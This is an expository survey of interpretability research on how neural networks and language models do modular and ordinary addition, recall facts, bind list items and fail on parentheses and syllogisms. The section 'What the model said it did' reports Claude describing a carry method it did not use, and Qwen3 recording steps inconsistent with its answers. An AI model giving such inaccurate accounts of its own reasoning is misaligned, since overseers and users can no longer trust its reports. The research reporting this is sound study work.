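A frequency can supply such a clue. With $p = 15$, the cosine at frequency 5 peaks at every candidate that has the same remainder as the right answer after division by 3. A prime modulus such as 113 has no such factors, so its frequencies pick out groups of candidates only approximately. At frequency 14, for example, candidates that are wrong by 8 or 16 score almost as highly as the right answer. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Adding the cosines at different frequencies selects the candidate that belongs to all the groups.

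They also estimate how many frequencies a network needs. If its $m$ frequencies are chosen at random and $m$ exceeds the natural logarithm of $p$, the right answer leads every other answer by about $0.16m$ at least half of the time. For $p = 113$ the logarithm is 4.7, close to the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' first network. The derivation relies on approximations, and their other four networks used only three or four frequencies, so the estimate is a better guide to how the number of frequencies grows with $p$ than to the minimum a network needs.

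The experiments cover MLPs and both kinds of transformer, with one to four layers. When McCracken and colleagues replaced the inputs to neurons with simple waves fitted to those inputs, most networks kept their perfect accuracy over a wide range of training settings. The number of frequencies a network used grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for moduli up to several thousand, except that MLPs with a single hidden layer and no learned representation of the numbers used every available frequency.

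The evidence for the comparison with the theorem is mixed. With a modulus of 66, networks disproportionately learned frequencies that produce exact groups, as the theorem would suggest. With a modulus of 91, which is 7 × 13, McCracken and colleagues found no such bias across 100,000 MLPs. They take this as a sign that exact and approximate groups serve the same purpose. It could equally mean that interference between waves is the important part of the mechanism and the theorem is only an analogy.

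*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct case against the distinction between Clock and Pizza networks. The researchers trained hundreds of networks and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. In Pizza networks, the inputs to these neurons form a disc, as expected if the network adds the two points on the circle. The inputs form the same disc in networks with ordinary attention, including the one that Zhong and colleagues published as an example of the Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

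This is good evidence that the two types of network begin in the same way. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain, since the logits of their two networks depend on $a-b$ to very different degrees. Sager and colleagues still use the distinction, and report that none of their networks implements the Pizza algorithm because the logits hardly depend on $a-b$. But their networks receive the two numbers through separate inputs, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had already found that networks of this design keep the two angles separate instead of adding the points. Sager and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with either view.

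### One mechanism or several?

Nanda and colleagues' network can be described as hundreds of neurons that each favour some candidates, as five frequencies that each give an ambiguous answer, or as one procedure that combines them. All three descriptions can be correct, and McCracken and colleagues think earlier studies disagreed partly because they compared networks at different levels of abstraction.

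The more abstract descriptions cover more networks but predict less about each. The approximate remainder account fits both of Zhong and colleagues' networks, but it doesn't predict what happens when only one circle is left. The Pizza network then fails on certain differences between the two numbers, while the other network's accuracy doesn't depend on the difference. Predicting this requires knowing how each network combines the two angles.

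Networks that use the same algorithm can differ in how well they tolerate losing neurons. Sager and colleagues changed the training procedure so that every neuron in a layer received an equally strong learning signal. The network still used several frequencies in the same way, but it spread the computation across about 254 of the layer's 256 neurons instead of 154, and it kept more of its accuracy when the researchers deleted neurons at random.

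## How do language models add two numbers?

Language models seem to do ordinary addition by combining partial answers that are each ambiguous alone. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "36+59=" with 95. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses 6 + 9 to work out that the last digit is 5, and only 95 fits both results.

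### Tracing the sum with an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model with 30 million features in place of the MLP neurons. They trained these features, only a few of which are active at a time, to approximate the MLP layers' outputs. For each prompt, they also copied the attention patterns (how strongly each head attends to each position) from the real model and added an error term wherever the features failed to reproduce the real values.

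An attribution graph is a diagram of this replacement model on a single prompt. Its nodes are mainly the active features, and its edges show how much each one contributes to later features and to the logits. The researchers removed the parts with little influence on the answer and grouped related features by hand. For 36 + 59, the simplified graph has two main paths:

- Rough size: "add something near 57" feeds "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds "the sum is near 92".
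- Last digit: "add something ending in 9" feeds "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which feeds "the sum ends in 5".

The researchers interpreted these features with operand plots. Each plot is a grid with one cell for every addition problem from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, shaded by the feature's activity at the equals sign. Pairs of numbers with the same sum lie on a diagonal, so a feature for an approximate sum appears as a diagonal band. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 appears as a pattern of evenly spaced dots.

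The step for 6 and 9 is a lookup in a memorised addition table. The network needs such a step because a simple threshold can't recognise every pair that ends in 5. Suppose that a feature becomes active when a contribution $f$ from the first digit plus a contribution $g$ from the second exceeds a threshold. Then

$$[f(6)+g(9)] + [f(7)+g(8)] = [f(6)+g(8)] + [f(7)+g(9)]$$

If 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both exceed the threshold, then at least one of 6 + 8 and 7 + 9 must exceed it too, although those sums end in 4 and 6. Separate features for particular pairs avoid this problem, and a later feature can combine the features for all pairs whose sums end in 5.

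#### Swapping one lookup for another

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in which the model has to predict the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the lookup features for 6 and 9 with those for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected. Suppressing the original features had only a weak direct effect on the output, but its indirect effect through later features was strong enough to change the answer.

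The same kind of feature can promote a wrong answer while helping to produce the right one. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the output "9" by default. Because the prompt includes another step, they also activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate result to compute 27.

#### What the graph leaves out

The error terms have no interpretation, and the graph does not explain why the heads attend where they do. The graph also covers only one run of the intact model, so it would not show a dormant backup. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The two paths are therefore a partial account of how Claude adds, from an example chosen because the method worked on it.

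### How accurate the estimate must be

Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so the rough pathway has to narrow the sum to at most ten consecutive numbers, of which only one can end in 5. If the estimate can be too high or too low, an error of up to 4 is always safe. With an error of up to 5, an estimate of 90 would fit both 85 and 95. For the estimate of 92, an error of up to 6 is safe, since 95 is the only number ending in 5 from 86 to 98.

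Rounding 36 and 59 to the nearest ten is not accurate enough, because it gives 40 + 60 = 100, which is equally far from 95 and 105. Even the exact tens digits leave two possibilities, 85 and 95, because the tens add up to 80 and the last digits can add anything from 0 to 18. The schoolbook method gets the right one by carrying a 1. Claude's method relies on the estimate instead, so the estimate must reflect that 6 and 9 are large digits as well as that 30 and 50 make 80.

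The pathways also need suitable strengths. Suppose the rough pathway adds 3 to the logit of 92 and 0.3 less for each step away from 92, while the last-digit pathway adds 2 to the logit of every number that ends in 5.

| Candidate | Rough pathway | Last-digit pathway | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 92 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| **95** | **2.1** | **2.0** | **4.1** |
| 105 | −0.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

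The model needs both pathways because the rough one alone would produce 92, and the last-digit one alone would give every number ending in 5 the same score. The last-digit pathway must also add more than 0.9 here, or 92 will still score highest.

### What the model said it did

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for the answer in that conversation contained the same rough-size and last-digit features as before. According to the researchers, the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately developed its method of adding during training. Its explanation was therefore poor evidence of the mechanisms it had used.

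Asking a model to write its steps before the answer does not guarantee a match either. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, a rule for adding column by column and asked it to record every step. It answered 90 of 100 five-digit sums correctly, but recorded the steps correctly for only 24 of those 90. For 55900 + 40560, its recorded steps lead to 100000, but it gave the correct answer, 96460.

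### Many simple rules

Researchers had already found neurons in other models that resemble Claude's features. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the middle and late MLP layers raise the logit of the answer. When the researchers kept about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those layers and set the rest to their averages, the model retained most of its performance on a given operation.

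Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active on subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection a bag of heuristics, because no single rule gives the answer and the rules have no fixed order. They sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation by type of rule, such as rules about the range of the result or about whether a number is even. These labels are approximate, because the researchers defined the types themselves and counted a neuron as a match if its activity overlapped enough with a rule.

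To test the rules, the researchers set all the neurons of one type to zero. On problems where that type's rule applied, average accuracy fell by 29 percentage points from about 95%. It did not fall further partly because other types of neuron supported the same answers. The rules are therefore partly redundant, even though each supplies only a small part of the logit. Removing 25 neurons per layer, chosen from several types that applied to the same problem, brought Pythia-6.9B's accuracy close to zero.

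Llama3-8B's mistakes also seem to come from adding weak contributions. On average, more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but the neurons for the problems it got wrong contributed slightly less in total to the right answer's logit.

### Numbers on circles

The rules describe when neurons are active, but not how the network represents the numbers themselves. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied this in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that a generalised helix approximates the vector at a number's token. The helix combines a straight line, which tracks the number's size, with circles of four periods $T$:

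$$h(a) \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right], \quad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The helix has nine coordinates, including one cosine and one sine for each period. The matrix $C$ maps them into the residual stream.

Researchers patched several versions of a number's vector into a GPT-J run with a different first number. The real vector raised the right answer's logit by 8.34, the helix (circles plus a line) by 7.21, and the circles alone by 6.83. A polynomial with nine terms raised it by only 3.09. Most of the information the model uses for addition therefore seems to lie on the circles.

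Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as in the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers' helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLP layers convert it into logits. On the circle with period 10, 36 and 59 are at positions 6 and 9, which add to 15 and wrap around to 5. On the circle with period 100, they add to 95.

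The helix is an incomplete description of how the models represent numbers. On division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, it did worse than a general statistical summary that used the same number of coordinates to describe the vectors.

#### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) identifies neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that add on such circles. Layer 18 contains 28 of them, about 0.2% of its neurons, in groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Setting all 28 to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that layer to zero instead lowered it only to 86%. Most of that smaller loss was on sums of two large numbers, so the researchers probably missed some neurons with long periods.

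The groups exclude different wrong answers. The table scores 95 against three rivals on each circle, using the cosine formula from the small modular networks with equal weights:

| Period | Margin over 96 | Margin over 85 | Margin over 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

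Short periods separate 95 from its neighbours, and long ones separate it from other numbers that end in 5. The circle with period 100 could identify 95 on its own, but only by a tiny margin over 96. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* suggests that the model may need the circles with shorter periods because of this imprecision, though the reason is still an open question. An ablation by Feucht and colleagues supports the idea. On questions about months, removing just the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the right answer to the months next to it.

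Each neuron in this layer multiplies two weighted sums of its input. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, one sum depends mainly on the first number and the other mainly on the second in about 17 of the 28 neurons. This could supply the multiplication that the Clock algorithm requires. On plain addition problems, however, both weighted sums depend on both numbers.

#### Adding months

The neurons Llama uses to add numbers also help it answer "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 and converts 14 to February, even though it represents months on a circle with twelve positions and could rotate directly from August to February.

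Feucht and colleagues showed this by patching the internal result of the month question into an ordinary addition problem. The model then tended to output 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. They also patched in results from questions that the model answers wrongly, such as "twenty months after October". The patched model gave the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of these cases, so the addition had often worked and the conversion back to a month had failed. They do not explain how that conversion works.

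Moving the sum along the circles also changed the month, but the researchers had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal. Goodfire therefore calls the account compelling but incomplete. The evidence for this shared module comes only from Llama-3.1-8B, although Claude's lookup features have a similarly wide range of uses. Queloz and Beckmann also point out that a single label can cover several interacting parts, as it does here.

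### One digit at a time

A model could also add the units, tens and hundreds separately. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, report evidence for this in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They looked for groups of neurons whose activity distinguishes problems by the digits in one position, then replaced one group's activity with its activity on a different sum.

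For example, moving the units group's activity from 261 + 512 (773) into 347 + 231 changed the latter's answer from 578 to 573. Llama 3 8B reads a three-digit number as a single token, so its tokeniser can't be responsible for separating the digits. Such swaps produced exactly the intended change in 51% of the model's addition problems for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the figures were about half as large.

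These tests left out sums that need a carry, such as 36 + 59. Carries are the hardest case for separate digit circuits because the units then affect the tens. Baeumel and colleagues ran a further experiment on Llama 3 8B and report that sums with carries use the same mechanisms.

### Do the accounts conflict?

The studies covered different models and problems, but with some overlap:

| Account | Models | Problems |
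|---|---|---|
| Rough size and last digit (Lindsey and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two-digit sums, and texts that imply a sum |
| Bag of heuristics (Nikankin and colleagues) | Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Four operations, on numbers up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B |
| Number helix (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Mainly sums of numbers from 0 to 99 |
| Digit circuits (Baeumel and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B | Three-digit addition and subtraction, mostly without carries |
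| Shared base-10 module (Feucht and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | Sums of numbers from 1 to 100, months, weekdays, hours |

GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B appear in both the heuristics study and the helix study, so a difference between models can't explain why the two accounts differ. But both accounts can describe the same neurons. For example, a neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 4, 5 or 6 follows a simple rule, so it counts as a heuristic. Its activity also rises and falls with period 10, so it can be part of a circle.

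Claude's two pathways also fit this picture. Circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 encode the last digit, while the longer periods and the straight line encode the approximate size. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes earlier work that found a similar split in a fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, where the MLP layers approximated the size of the answer and the attention layers handled the exact remainders. In GPT-J the MLP layers seem to build both parts, so models may split addition in similar ways but use different components.

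The studies report very different numbers of neurons, but they also used different criteria to select them. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of the digit circuits, compared with 1.5% for the heuristics and 0.2% for the module in Llama-3.1-8B. The 60% probably includes many neurons that matter little, because a neuron's activity can vary with a digit without affecting the answer.

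Nikankin and colleagues do object to one part of the circle account. They consider Fourier features, the waves that form the circles, only a partial view, because many other rules also contribute. Their account gives the rules no order, which seems to conflict with the stages that the helix and module studies describe. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, patching could change the input month separately just before the MLP in layer 18, but mostly failed after that MLP, when the result had appeared. The heuristics account can accommodate some of this, because it includes neurons that respond to one number and prepare information for later layers, but describing the mechanism as a bag leaves out the order of those steps.

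The accounts also make different predictions about the tens digit. If a model combines a last digit with a rough estimate, it should output the nearest number with that last digit. If it has a separate tens circuit, the tens digit should stay the same. Changing the last digit of 579 to 1 would test this, because the first account predicts 581 and the second predicts 571. The swap in Claude doesn't distinguish between them, since both predict 1998.

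The averages from the digit experiments are consistent with both. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units group lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points. About 31 of those points went to the answer with only the units digit changed, and 18 went to other mixtures of digits from the two answers. The remaining 30 went to numbers outside those mixtures, which could include answers like 581.

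Most of the evidence fits the same general account, in which models combine partial signals about the last digit and the size of the sum to produce an answer. The studies describe this process at the level of neurons, circles or digits. It remains unclear how the models determine the tens digit, and whether they all do so in the same way.

### Longer numbers

These studies mostly used numbers with three digits or fewer. Longer sums are harder because a carry can pass through many columns, as in 999,999 + 1. *Close enough?* cites a finding that errors in ten-digit sums tend to be off by one, because noise pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits.

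A network with useful circular representations of numbers may still lack a method that extends to such numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found periodic representations in all the kinds of language model it examined, but a linear classifier could separate numbers by remainder only with certain combinations of training data, architecture, tokeniser and optimiser. Periodic representations are therefore weak evidence that a model can use them for exact arithmetic.

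Barman and colleagues tested the link more directly. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on sums of numbers with up to 15 digits, either in the ordinary way or with extra number features and training targets. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal vectors, to recover the last digit of sums of numbers from 0 to 999.

| Training | Last digit recovered | Accuracy up to 15 digits | 16–17 digits | 18–19 digits |
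|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.7% | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| With number features | 84.8% | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |

The extra training made the last digit much easier for the probe to recover and improved accuracy on slightly longer numbers, but accuracy still collapsed at 18 digits. The ordinary model also did well on familiar lengths, even though the probe could barely recover the last digit, so good accuracy at those lengths apparently did not require the digit to be easy to recover.

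The probe covered only short numbers, however, and even after the extra training it recovered the last two digits of the sum just 9.6% of the time. Barman and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests don't distinguish a model that represents long numbers badly from one that represents them well but fails to apply the procedure for adding them.

A further experiment suggests that much of the difficulty is in lining up the digits. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B on numbers of up to 20 digits and gave it an explicit signal for each digit's column, but no procedure for carrying. Accuracy on numbers with 23 or 24 digits rose from zero to 34%.

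## What happens when mechanisms agree or disagree about the answer?

When a language model completes "The Colosseum is in the country of" with "Italy", some of its components raise the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, and others raise the scores of country names. "Italy" gets a boost from both. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, call this pattern the additive motif. Several different mechanisms each raise the score of the right answer along with the scores of some wrong ones, and the right answer wins because their contributions to it add up.

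### Facts as overlapping sets

Chughtai and colleagues examined 106 prompts about facts such as a country's capital or an athlete's sport, mainly in the model Pythia-2.8B. They found four kinds of component that add directly to the answer's logit:

- Subject heads attend to the subject ("The Colosseum") and raise words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads attend to the relation ("is in the country of") and raise many countries, whatever the subject is.
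- Mixed heads attend to both and raise words of both kinds.
- MLP layers raise many countries without favouring the right one.

An attention head's output is a weighted sum of what it takes from each earlier word, so its direct contribution to a logit can be split by word. The researchers called a head a subject head if more than ten times as much of its contribution to the right answer's logit came from the subject's words as from the relation's words, and a relation head if the reverse was true. They called the heads in between mixed, and they acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

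Subject heads promote the same words even when the question is about something else. For example, one still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The relation heads seem equally insensitive to the subject, since patching the main ones did not lower performance on average.

The following invented scores show how the four kinds of component can combine:

| Candidate | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers | Total |
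|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Italy** | **1.5** | **1.0** | **1.3** | **0.6** | **4.4** |
| Rome | 2.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Spain | 0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

The subject heads alone would produce "Rome", and the relation heads or the MLP layers alone would produce "Spain". Together they put "Italy" ahead by 1.8. The real model's ranking is similar. For the Colosseum, its highest-scoring word was "Italy", followed by "Albania" and "Rome". For the Eiffel Tower, it was "France", followed by "Belgium" and "Paris".

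A mechanism's apparent role depends on which wrong answer we compare with the right one. In the table, the relation heads add 1.0 to the logit difference between Italy and Rome but subtract 0.2 from the difference between Italy and Spain, so a researcher who used only Spain as the wrong answer might call them opposing components. Chughtai and colleagues make a related criticism of the name-completion study. The difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" cancels any contribution that raises all names equally, so it cannot explain why the model outputs a name at all.

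They also give a simple example of the additive motif. To decide whether a number is divisible by 6, a network could add 1 to its score if the number is even, add 1 if it is divisible by 3, and always subtract 1.5. The score is then 0.5 for multiples of 6 and −0.5 or less for all other numbers. The two tests form an ADDER if we measure the score, but an AND if we measure the decision, because the score is positive only when both tests pass.

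Chughtai and colleagues found similar types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, though preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. They did not measure how much each mechanism matters. They also kept only prompts where the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring words, so the study describes how the mechanisms combine when recall works but provides little evidence about why it fails.

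### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The attribution graph that Lindsey and colleagues built for this prompt shows both. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas group and the capital group then both promote "Austin". A shortcut also leads from Dallas to Austin without passing through the Texas features.

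The researchers tested the graph on the real model by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the group that promotes capitals, the model no longer answered with a capital. As with the Colosseum, removing one constraint left the model with candidates that fitted the other.

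Replacing the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce California's capital.

These interventions reveal less about the shortcut. Inhibiting the Dallas features disrupts both routes. The swap leaves the Dallas features active, so the shortcut presumably still promoted "Austin" and the altered two-step route outweighed it. But the researchers chose how strongly to activate the California features, so the result does not measure each route's contribution in the intact model. To measure that, they would have to block the Texas route completely and see how much of Austin's lead remained.

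The Texas and capital features are complementary, while the two-step route and the shortcut may be redundant.

### Finding the right item in a list

Models also combine mechanisms when the answer is in the prompt. Suppose a prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and then asks what Tim loves. Earlier research suggested that models answer such questions by position, so that the model works out that Tim is in the fourth pair and retrieves the drink from the fourth pair. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that this works poorly in long lists and that models use two other mechanisms as well:

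- The positional mechanism retrieves the answer from a place in the list, here the fourth pair.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question, "Tim", to find the word paired with it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, "tea", which an earlier step has already found.

These models need something like the reflexive mechanism because attention cannot use later tokens. When the model processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it has not yet reached "tea", so it cannot store at "Tim" the fact that he loves tea. The lexical mechanism therefore cannot answer "Who loves tea?" The model first has to find a pointer to "Tim", which later layers use to retrieve the name.

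#### Telling the mechanisms apart

In a normal prompt all three mechanisms lead to the same word, so the answer does not reveal which of them the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them by patching from a second prompt. In this one, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They took the residual stream at the last word of the second prompt, from the layer just before the model retrieves the answer, and put it into the run on the first prompt. Each mechanism now predicts a different answer:

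| Mechanism | What the patched signal picks out | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair in the list | jam |
| Lexical | The word paired with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | pie |
| None of them | Tim's pair, as before | tea |

If the model outputs "pie", the patch could still have carried the finished answer instead of a pointer to it. The researchers therefore changed the second prompt so that Ann loved cod, which did not appear in the first prompt. A finished answer would make the model output "cod", while a pointer would have nothing to point to. Patching at the original layer did not produce "cod", but patching one layer later did. The signal was therefore a pointer at the original layer and an answer by the next.

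#### When each one dominates

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism largely determined the answer for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the correct position, so the model seemed to represent the position only approximately.

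The other two mechanisms, the reflexive and the lexical, are more precise and matter most in the middle of the list. Their relative importance depends on the answer's position in its group. In groups of three items, the model relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism if the answer came first, mainly on the lexical mechanism if it came last, and on both if it came second.

#### Predicting the mixture

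The researchers then tried to predict the model's probabilities by adding the three signals. For each group $i$ in the list, the predicted score is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms pick out. The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, whose width $\sigma$ depends on the position. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each contribute to only one group. Their weights also vary with position.

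The table gives the similarity between predicted and actual probabilities in Gemma 2 2B, where 1 means they are identical:

| Version | Answer first in group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
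| Same probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Even a prediction with no information scores about 0.5 (last row), so that score is easier to reach than it looks. The older account, in which the model always uses the exact position, scores slightly lower because it often makes wrong predictions with high confidence.

The score of 0.95 measures how closely the formula matches the model's average probabilities, not the share of individual answers it predicts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged over 150 patched runs for each combination of positions, which removes much of the variation between prompts. They also found that the mechanisms influence one another, although a simple sum still describes the averages well. The lexical signal is stronger when it picks out a group near the one the positional mechanism picks out, and weaker when that group is close to the reflexive mechanism's.

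The balance also changes in longer texts. When up to 10,000 tokens of irrelevant sentences separated the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise, especially in the first half of the list. The researchers suggest this could explain why models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

### Unbalanced parentheses

Some errors might occur because components that favour the right answer contribute less than those that favour a wrong one. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) investigated this in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models had to close a line of code such as `print(str(str(str(123` with the right number of parentheses. Each model's vocabulary has a separate token for each of one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the task is to choose between four tokens. All the models did well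 when one or two parentheses were needed, but every GPT-2 model got 0% when four were needed.

The researchers calculated how much each head and neuron contributed directly to the four tokens, and counted a component as correct if it favoured the right one. They called a component's mechanism sound if the component was correct at least 70% of the time for more than one of the four answers. Such components were rare. Of the 1,024 heads in CodeLlama-7B, 27 reached 70% for a single answer, six for two answers and one for all four. That head was correct almost every time, whereas the full model averaged 96%.

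A component may be accurate for a single answer without distinguishing between prompts. A head that favours four parentheses on every prompt is right whenever the answer is four and wrong otherwise. Most components also raised wrong tokens along with the right one. For example, one neuron in CodeLlama-7B favours one parenthesis when its activity is negative, but raises both three and four when it is positive, so it cannot distinguish three from four.

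#### Strengthening the sound heads

Rai and colleagues ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the most reliable ones by a number between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four parentheses. Strengthening 60 brought every model to about 100% on all four versions of the task, except GPT-2 small on four parentheses. They used the same heads and multiplier for all four versions, and accuracy on one and two parentheses stayed nearly perfect, so the intervention did more than make the models favour longer tokens.

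As a hypothetical example, suppose the sound heads add 2 to the logit difference between four and three parentheses, and everything else subtracts 3. The difference is then -1, so the model prefers the wrong token. Multiplying the sound heads' contribution by 1.6 raises it to 3.2, which makes the difference 0.2, so the model prefers the right token.

This is fairly strong evidence that GPT-2 XL failed because other contributions outweighed those of the sound heads, which were active on the prompts and favoured the right token even though the model's answer was wrong. It is weaker evidence about where the opposing contributions came from. In the invented example, the opposing 3 could come from faulty counting mechanisms, from a fixed preference for a more common token, or from late layers that suppress whichever answer is leading. Strengthening the sound heads would correct the answer in all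 three cases, so it can't distinguish between them. Removing the supposedly faulty components would be a more direct test.

The strengthened heads may also work partly by sending a larger signal to later components. In GPT-2 medium, strengthening ten well-chosen heads gave about 100% accuracy. When the researchers also strengthened five heads that contribute to the task only indirectly, accuracy fell to 4%.

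Some errors seem to have causes other than inaccurate heads outweighing accurate ones. GPT-2 small had about as many heads that were accurate on four parentheses as GPT-2 medium did, but strengthening those heads did not fix its answers, and Rai and colleagues could not explain why. On arithmetic, strengthening accurate heads raised Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on multiplication from 14% to 35%, but GPT-2 XL's accuracy on addition stayed at 0%, perhaps because that model has no heads that add correctly.

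Queloz and Beckmann list further reasons why a model with a sound mechanism might still fail. The mechanism may never activate, it may receive the wrong information about the case, or the model may have too few computational steps to use it. Rai and colleagues add that their artificial prompts may exaggerate how well the method works.

### Valid arguments with implausible conclusions

A syllogism is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if every premise is false. According to *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), both people and language models tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions as valid and reject those with unbelievable ones. Queloz and Beckmann attribute this to interference, in which mechanisms that respond to an argument's content override a circuit that evaluates its form. Neither of the two studies they cite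 fully establishes this explanation.

#### A circuit for completing syllogisms

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) traces how GPT-2 medium completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The right answer is C, but B is a likely error because it followed "A are" earlier in the text, and some fairly early heads do copy it. Other heads detect that B occurs twice, and head 11.10 (unrelated to head 11.10 in GPT-2 small) uses this to lower B's logit. Later heads carry this signal and C to the last word. So even the part of the model that follows the argument's form works by correcting an initial tendency towards the wrong answer.

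When the terms were letters, this circuit alone matched the full model's logit difference. It also recovered much of the difference for sentences with true premises. For sentences with false premises, such as "All people are blond", removing the circuit still impaired the model, but the circuit alone could not match the full model. Kim and colleagues suggest that heads encoding world knowledge interfere with the circuit.

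The circuit did worse without the rest of the model, so on balance the other heads seem to have supported the right answer. If they had been outweighing the circuit, removing them should have improved the result. A simpler explanation is that the circuit is incomplete for these sentences.

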